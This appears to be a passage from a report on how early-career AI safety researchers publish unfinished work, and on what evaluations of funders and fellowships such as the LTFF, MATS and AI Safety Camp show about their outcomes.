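Machine-written posts make unfinished work harder to judge. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, writes in *Raemon's Shortform* that the moderators used to handle 15 to 20 submissions a day from people who believed they had awakened something in a chatbot. These are now rarer, and more people write that they and ChatGPT have spent months on machine-learning experiments, with the right technical vocabulary. An honest beginner's rough post can look much the same at first glance, so dated notes or a history of sensible comments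 would help to tell them apart.

Readers may also treat a weak early result as established. Kantamneni's team posted early findings on sparse autoencoders a few months before the full paper. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the results had become "substantially more negative", so anyone who read only the first post would have been too optimistic. The team had repeatedly seen autoencoders do well at first, but the improvement disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

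Waiting would have prevented this, but polish alone does not, since readers misunderstood even Alexander Turner's formal papers on power-seeking. Stating at the top which comparisons are missing is probably more effective. If the finding changes later, the author should correct the original post as well as writing a new one, because people will keep following links to the old one.

The risk to a beginner's reputation is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, half of all ideas are good, and skilled researchers get 80% of the good ones to work, compared with 20% for unskilled ones. A funder who starts out 95% sure that an established team is skilled, and 50% sure that a beginner is, should drop to about 93% and 40% if each reports only that an idea failed. The funder is therefore likely to attribute a failed autoencoder project at Google DeepMind to the method, but to attribute the same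 failure by a beginner partly to the beginner's lack of skill.

But most beginners with a failed project have nothing else to show, and a funder may well think worse of them if they show nothing. A report that shows careful work can also raise the funder's opinion, which the calculation leaves out. Boris reduced the risk further by opening his post with links to three projects that had gone better. Someone whose only project has failed could instead ask a mentor to comment publicly on how well they tested it.

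Some people might publish early to claim an idea without doing the work. If one researcher posts a sketch and another spends six months making it work, both may expect the credit, and others may stay away from a question that seems taken. Nanda described the opposite problem in academia, where researchers avoid discussing partial results because another team might publish first. He thought organisations outside academia had an advantage because most of their staff weren't aiming for academic careers. An independent researcher who wants a PhD place doesn't have this advantage.

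A dated post at least shows who did what and when. The author should claim only the work they have finished and say whether they intend to continue, so that others know if they are free to take over. Posting early doesn't rule out a paper. Boris later turned one of his blog posts into a paper submission.

Work that could help people build dangerous AI or misuse AI is an exception. Conjecture excluded it from its promise to publish faster, and had a written policy on hazardous information that bound all its employees. It knew of no other organisation that had publicly committed to a similar policy. Researchers can often publish the question and the result while leaving out the risky details. Smith and colleagues' list of jailbreaks, for instance, refers to four that were already public and describes two of the team's own in a line each. Beginners may not recognise a dangerous detail and can't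 reliably withdraw it once it is online, so they should ask a mentor or grantmaker before posting if they have any doubt.

### Which format suits unfinished work?

| Format | Who checks it | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Research log | Usually nobody, or a mentor | Showing how a project developed |
| Forum post | Whoever decides to comment | Dead ends, small results, requests for criticism |
| Workshop paper | Reviewers, often quickly | A coherent early result, and meeting people |
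| Report to the funder only | The grant manager, if there is time | Sensitive work, or evidence for renewal |
| Registered report | Reviewers, before the work begins | A planned test of a clear hypothesis |
| Alignment Journal | Paid reviewers | Finished theory, including theory that failed |

A research log takes the least effort because the researcher writes it anyway, but few outsiders will read months of notes, so it works best as a link from a short post. People who find writing difficult could record a conversation instead. Bergal and colleagues report a grant of $23,544 for 12 episodes of a podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews alignment researchers, or just under $2,000 an episode. Bergal supported it partly because informal conversations can show better than published work why someone did the research and how confident they are.

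Forum posts are probably the best default. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which also tracks approaches that didn't work out, went through a year of posts on the Alignment Forum. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so an author should put the result in the title or first paragraph. In its April 2026 plans, the Alignment Journal pointed out that forums are extremely fast, but only the most popular posts get a thorough expert review.

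According to the same plans, workshops (small meetings often held alongside a conference) sometimes support high-quality research, but they are bad at filtering out poor work, cost a lot to attend and don't provide a formal publication. The cost may rule them out for someone with no employer to pay for the flight.

A private report avoids embarrassment and keeps sensitive details from the public. The LTFF gave Solomon Sia $71,000 for six months to explore improvements to the regulation of prediction markets in the United States, with a written report going to EA Funds. Private reporting suits work that depends on frank conversations with officials. But other researchers can't learn from a private report, and even the funder may struggle to judge the outcome. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated Sia's grant, was still unsure afterwards how happy to be with it.

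With a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the question and method before the study has results, and the journal commits to publishing it whatever the results are. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports, or 50% excluding replications of earlier studies.

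Some of this gap may come from researchers choosing the registered format for hypotheses they already doubted, but it is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it. The format doesn't suit a three-month stipend, because the researcher can't begin until the reviewers have finished. It also doesn't suit exploratory work, where nobody knows the right hypothesis yet. A beginner could get part of the benefit by posting a dated plan for the test on a forum before running it.

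### The Alignment Journal

Alignment research now has its own peer-reviewed journal. It opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. At that point its home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

The journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for being early, and publishes a summary of the review with each paper. In the April plans, a reviewer writes this summary to tell readers about the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who should read it. This would make it harder to cite a weak result as established. The team had tried the summaries on a set of conference papers, paying reviewers $100 for each one, and there were very few of the arguments it had expected between reviewers and authors.

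The scope that the Alignment Journal announced in September includes negative results such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can state why they failed. This is promising for theorists, who have trouble showing a funder anything after six months without a theorem. One of the senior editors is Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work the LTFF helped to fund.

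Most beginners' experiments won't qualify for the journal, which looks for claims whose importance doesn't depend on a particular model, dataset or benchmark. It rejects without review any interpretability paper that reports what someone found in a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Boris's multiplication project would almost certainly fail this test, and Smith and colleagues' findings might too. A paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, which is a hard standard for half-finished work to meet.

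The journal requires authors to post a preprint under their own names before submitting, so a rejected paper stays public. It has no registered reports so far, which are studies accepted on the strength of their design. When a reader asked about them, one of the people running the journal thought they were probably a low priority, because foundational research seemed less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology.

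### What should an unfinished write-up state?

A page or two is often enough if it tells the reader:

- the question, and what answer would have changed the author's mind
- what the author ran, including the model, the number of examples and the methods used for comparison, with code that a stranger can open
- what the author didn't check, such as other models, simpler explanations or possible bugs
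- how confident the author is in each main claim, preferably as a rough percentage
- why the work stopped, and whether somebody else should continue it

Authors are most often unclear about the last of these. An idea that failed a good test is very different from one that somebody dropped because they found a job. Boris said he abandoned ITDA because he doubted its quality and lacked time, so a reader can't tell whether he would have continued with another free month. Smith and colleagues were clearer. They said they were giving work on autoencoders lower priority but not abandoning it, named the research they would do instead, and described the kind of progress that might lead them to return to it.

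Beginners could also include their mistakes. The reader who went through Boris's projects looked for embarrassing mistakes and found none, which made the post less relatable. The reader argued that newcomers tend to repeat the same errors, and that some of these errors are invisible to the experienced researchers who could correct them. Admitting mistakes is hard for someone who is about to apply for money, but a funder could make it easier by telling grantees that an honest account of an error will count in their favour.

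### Should funders pay for the writing?

The LTFF's grant to finish a paper on computing power and AI governance was cheap even by the fund's own standards. The fund paid $1,200 for 40 hours, or $30 an hour, while the $8,000 a month it paid people continuing MATS projects is about $50 an hour for a 160-hour month.

A funder could make a write-up part of a first grant by adding a week's pay to a six-month stipend and paying it when the grantee delivers the write-up. The payment shouldn't depend on the research results. Adding the money is fairer than holding back part of the stipend, which the grantee may need for rent.

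The funder could also make a standing offer to pay former grantees for write-ups, since many of them have notes from projects they left for a job. At $1,200 each, $50,000 would buy about 41 write-ups, and would pay for itself if three or four of them each saved someone two months of work, valued at the MATS rate. But people who have moved to well-paid jobs may not work evenings for $30 an hour, so the rate might have to be higher.

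Payment should not depend on producing something that looks like a paper, since AI agents can now do that. The grantee's time is better spent describing the gaps in the work and the reasons for stopping, which a reader can't learn from the code.

Paying an expert to review the work may also be worthwhile. Under the example rates in the Alignment Journal's April plans, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or $200 for a five-page report. A public comment from an expert who has checked an unproven researcher's work could matter more to the next funder than another month of polishing, which would cost 40 times as much as the review.

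## What became of the people who were funded?

The LTFF made more than 820 grants over nine years, and nobody seems to have published a full account of how they turned out. In 2023 a reader asked its managers what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. One manager replied that the fund was evaluating past grants, particularly those for upskilling, and hoped to share figures within months. The managers wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluation to reduce bias.

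In 2024 the director of EA Funds said it had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results. He didn't say who did them or what they found. He hoped to make public evaluations a priority later that year, but none seems to have appeared before the fund began to close. The fund managers' own lightweight checks suggested that upskilling grants often sped people up, but the managers gave no numbers.

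The director was answering a critic who had looked for the results of a $100,000 grant to a games company. The grant was for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off, and almost two years later the critic could find no trace of the game. The manager who had assessed the grant said he probably wouldn't make the grant again, and that most early-stage ventures end this way. The director believed the recipient had put in the promised hours. The fund could draw on grantees' six-monthly progress reports for an evaluation, but outsiders could only search the web.

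One reader suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation. Over the LTFF's lifetime, that would have been about $700,000, enough to fund about 16 grants.

The 2021 web search is still the nearest thing to an evaluation. It turned up very little about six of 23 early grants. The evaluator judged that 11 of the other 17 had met or beaten expectations and six had fallen short, so the success rate was between 48% and 74%, depending on how the six unknown grants turned out. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the rest, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to back unproven researchers. But the sample is tiny and included only one upskilling grant.

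### Giving What We Can's review of the fund

Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, reviewed the LTFF in 2023, recommended it as a top-rated fund and gave it half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) gives the reasons: the LTFF had good applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and room for more money, and the reviewers knew of no clearly better option. The reviewers also wanted the fund's managers to record more and better reasoning for their grants, and to reply faster.

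These findings cover how the fund worked, so a donor can't learn from them what the grantees went on to do. The reviewers spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. They reported conflicts of interest, limited access to information and a lack of expertise in the field.

More time might not have helped much. Experts often disagree about whether a grant in this area did good or harm, according to *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), which covers another fund from the same round. The reviewers could not justify preferring either fund, so they split their money evenly. With so little evidence, they could have missed a large difference between the funds.

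Giving What We Can lists re-evaluating the LTFF among its next priorities in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Now that the fund is closing, a second review would mainly help its successor.

### Where MATS alumni work

MATS reports that 80% of the people who finished its programme before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Including those who finished in 2025, the share working directly in the field is 75%, perhaps because the newest alumni are still looking for jobs. MATS also counts more than 150 papers from its 446 fellows, but this doesn't show how many fellows published, because some papers have several fellows as authors and some fellows have written several papers.

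It isn't always clear who counts as working in AI safety. MATS reports that in a 2024 survey, three alumni of its full programme said they were working on AI capabilities. Someone else might have counted two of them as working in safety, since one described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was building start-ups meant to make AI safer.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies. If all the respondents were among the 446 fellows, at least 28% of those eligible answered. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented in the sample, and treats the answers as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

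MATS also tracks published papers, which doesn't depend on survey responses. But publication is a narrow measure, as MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* points out. An alumnus who does unpublished security work for a government would count as a failure.

Much less is known about other fellowships. One researcher looked up 647 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS, and also arrived at roughly 80%, using AI tools and quick personal judgements. About 30 of them (4.5%) were at leading AI companies but not on safety teams. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, urges caution about the 80%, saying that the true share is probably not much higher and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

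The same review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If 80% stay in the field, 1,600 to 2,000 newcomers from one year's programmes will need jobs or grants. Employers are already short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they pick the few who can work alone. Placement rates from 2023 or 2024 may therefore overstate the chances of somebody starting now.

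### How many researchers did AI Safety Camp produce?

Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp in more detail than anyone has assessed the LTFF. The camp's organisers commissioned the work and commented on a draft. Arb's two directors, one of them Yagudin, had attended the camp, but Holton did the investigation independently of them.

Holton looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project. He then excluded everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the sample, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

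The survey was weaker evidence because only 24 of the 249 participants, about 10%, replied. Four of them, or 17%, called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share of all participants is 1.6%. The estimate therefore varies tenfold depending on what one assumes about the people who didn't reply.

Holton settled on a rate of 5% to 10%. The camp's proposed budget was $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 people, and he estimated that each new researcher would cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000. That range pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one. The other two pairings give $6,000 and $60,000, and a rate of 1.6% gives $37,500 to $187,500.

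Even the middle figures compare well with the LTFF's upskilling grants, which cost $53,000 for a year. But the comparison overstates the camp's advantage, because someone who decides on a career in AI safety after a few weeks of teamwork may then need an upskilling grant as well. Holton and Yagudin similarly point out that the two kinds of spending support people at different stages.

They also found that projects that began at the camp raised about $600,000 in outside grants. Among projects that got any funding, the median initial amount was $20,000. Fourteen of 20 respondents had mentioned the camp in job applications, and two of these thought it had been crucial. The organisers' list of jobs includes two founders and four employees of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be heading for the field anyway, and was surprised to find clear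 exceptions. He did not assess how good their research was.

### The dispute over the camp's funding

Holton's preliminary cost estimate appeared in an appeal for money. In early 2024 the organisers wrote that their own savings were running out and that this might be the last camp. According to AI Safety Camp, 130 people were taking part in 26 projects. One donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000. A further $21,000 might pay for a minimal camp the following year.

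A reader thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. The arguments that followed were mostly about how to interpret facts that both sides accepted.

One critic took the short list of published papers as a sign that the camp had got worse. An alumnus replied that the list had only eight papers, going back to 2018, which was too few to show a decline. He added that the number of papers had never tracked the camp's usefulness. The organisers said they were training people, and that their alumni's later papers weren't on the list. They counted about 50 pieces of research, including forum posts.

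The critic also compared the camp unfavourably with MATS, which has better-known mentors and stronger applicants. One organiser agreed that the camp's participants were weaker on average. She said this was the point of the programme, because it gave a chance to people MATS would turn away, some of whom later got into MATS. A former participant in both thought the camp had done less for him than MATS, but guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much.

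The alumni were the organisers' best evidence. The donor of the €5,000, a researcher at Apollo, thought he might never have entered the field without the camp. He said that four of the six people on his team had attended one. But the camp had changed since then. Less experienced people now led many of the projects, and one organiser, who believed safe superhuman AI is impossible, accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress. Holton's 101 people came from earlier camps, so a funder couldn't judge from his results whether the current version was as good.

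The alumnus also said he wasn't impressed by the field's funders and didn't consider their refusal strong evidence. The organisers seem to have had the stronger argument about papers, since a beginners' programme can succeed without producing any. The doubts about the new format were reasonable, but running it again would have settled them cheaply. A minimal camp would have cost about $28,000, less than the average LTFF grant, and if it had produced a single new researcher, that cost would have been within Holton's range.

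### Why success rates mislead

If half of a programme's alumni work in the field, and 60% of them answer a survey but only 20% of the others do, 75% of the respondents will work in the field. A missing reply doesn't prove that a project failed, though. When Scott Alexander asked the people he had funded for news, many didn't reply, and many told him the request had gone to their spam folder, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*.

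Following up with everyone would fix that problem, but it wouldn't show how many alumni entered the field because of MATS. The programme picks such promising people that many of them would have entered it anyway. Nobody has published the real figure, but suppose 60% of the applicants it narrowly rejects find work in AI safety. The programme would then account for 20 percentage points of the 80%. In summer 2026, each fellow received $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, not counting housing and staff. At those rates, the programme would spend about $34,000 for each alumnus in the field and $135,000 for each one who wouldn't otherwise be there.

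Alumni often describe a smaller effect than a change of career. One told MATS in a survey that the program had sped things up by more than six months and somewhat improved the outcome. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, so the money may have mattered less to them than the mentor.

Several programmes can also count the same person as a success. Of the 647 fellowship alumni, 139 had been through at least one other fellowship. If a camp, a fellowship and a funder all include the same researcher, adding up their reports counts that person three times.

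Finally, a few people may produce most of the value. Suppose a fund makes 20 grants of $40,000, with these results (again invented):

| Result | Grants | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 14 | $0 | $0 |
| A modest contribution | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| A good one | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| An outstanding one | 1 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The median grant produces nothing, but the average grant produces $120,000 in value, three times its cost. Excluding the outstanding researcher, the average is about $21,000, roughly half the cost of a grant. Someone who checks eight of the 20 grants at random has a 60% chance of missing that researcher, and will then probably conclude that the fund wastes its money.

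Counting successes doesn't measure how much value the grants produced, because the count is the same whether the best grant was worth $2 million or $200,000. This is why readers disagreed about the 2021 search. The evaluator was at first disappointed that so few grants had succeeded, while one reader thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that, given the results, a single grant could have produced 99% of the value.

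### What would a better study look like?

A study of the effect of funding would compare people who got grants with similar people who didn't, as economists have done with scientists who narrowly won or missed a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's records may already allow a rough version. Its managers raised the funding threshold after October 2022, so an applicant who scored 2.2 that month got a grant, while one with the same score in January 2023 did not. Anyone with access to the scores could look up where both groups are now.

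The groups are small. Bergal and colleagues report 327 grants over 16 months, or about 20 a month. At that rate, the fund had made about 220 grants in 2022 before the change, and about 60 of them (28%) would have fallen below the new bar. Comparing 60 people with 60 others would probably detect a difference as large as 75% versus 50% still in the field, but not a difference of 10 percentage points. FTX also collapsed at about the time the bar rose, so the people who missed out had fewer other funders. This could make the grants look more important than they would be in a normal year.

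A lottery would allow a cleaner comparison between applicants who were funded and those who weren't. The funder would approve the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly weak ones and choose at random among the rest. Three years later, someone would look up the jobs and published work of everyone in the lottery, so that unfunded applicants wouldn't need to answer a survey. An expert would then judge each person's best piece of research without knowing who had been funded.

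If a grant raises the chance of still being in the field from 50% to 65%, the study needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At its peak, the LTFF received about 880 applications a year. If one in ten was borderline, it would have needed almost four years to find enough people, and then three more to follow them up. If 40% of the unfunded applicants found equivalent money elsewhere, the gap would shrink to 9 points, and the study would need about 460 people in each group, or more than ten years of applications. The Transformative AI Fund's seed money pays for only about two dozen grants, so several funders would have to pool their borderline cases.

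Measuring the value of the research is harder still. If each kind of useful result in the 20 invented grants would have been half as likely without funding, a study that only counted whether people produced anything useful would need about 120 people in each group. A study that compared the average value of their work would need more than 600 in each group, because one or two outstanding people affect the average so much. Funders could therefore learn whether grants keep people in the field long before they learned whether the research was worth the money.

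A fund manager can hardly be sure that an application scored 2.6 is better than one scored 2.4, so drawing lots near the funding bar loses little, though some grantmakers would object that it wastes their judgement. One commenter on the 2021 search suggested that a fund which prefers safe-looking projects could do worse than a lottery because it would screen out the rare big successes, but he doubted that this was true of the LTFF.

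A draw at least treats everyone in it alike, though applicants may feel that it doesn't take their work seriously. Funders already reject people for reasons that have little to do with merit, such as applying in August instead of June 2023. Managers would still have to exclude anyone they thought might do harm, and tell applicants in advance how the draw works.

A more serious objection is that the results would apply only to borderline applicants. A stipend might help them little and a brilliant outsider a great deal, or the reverse. The results would also come late. Following up in 2030 with people who entered a draw in 2027 would show how well a stipend worked for beginners in 2027, but by 2030 AI systems may be doing much of the work that beginners now learn on.
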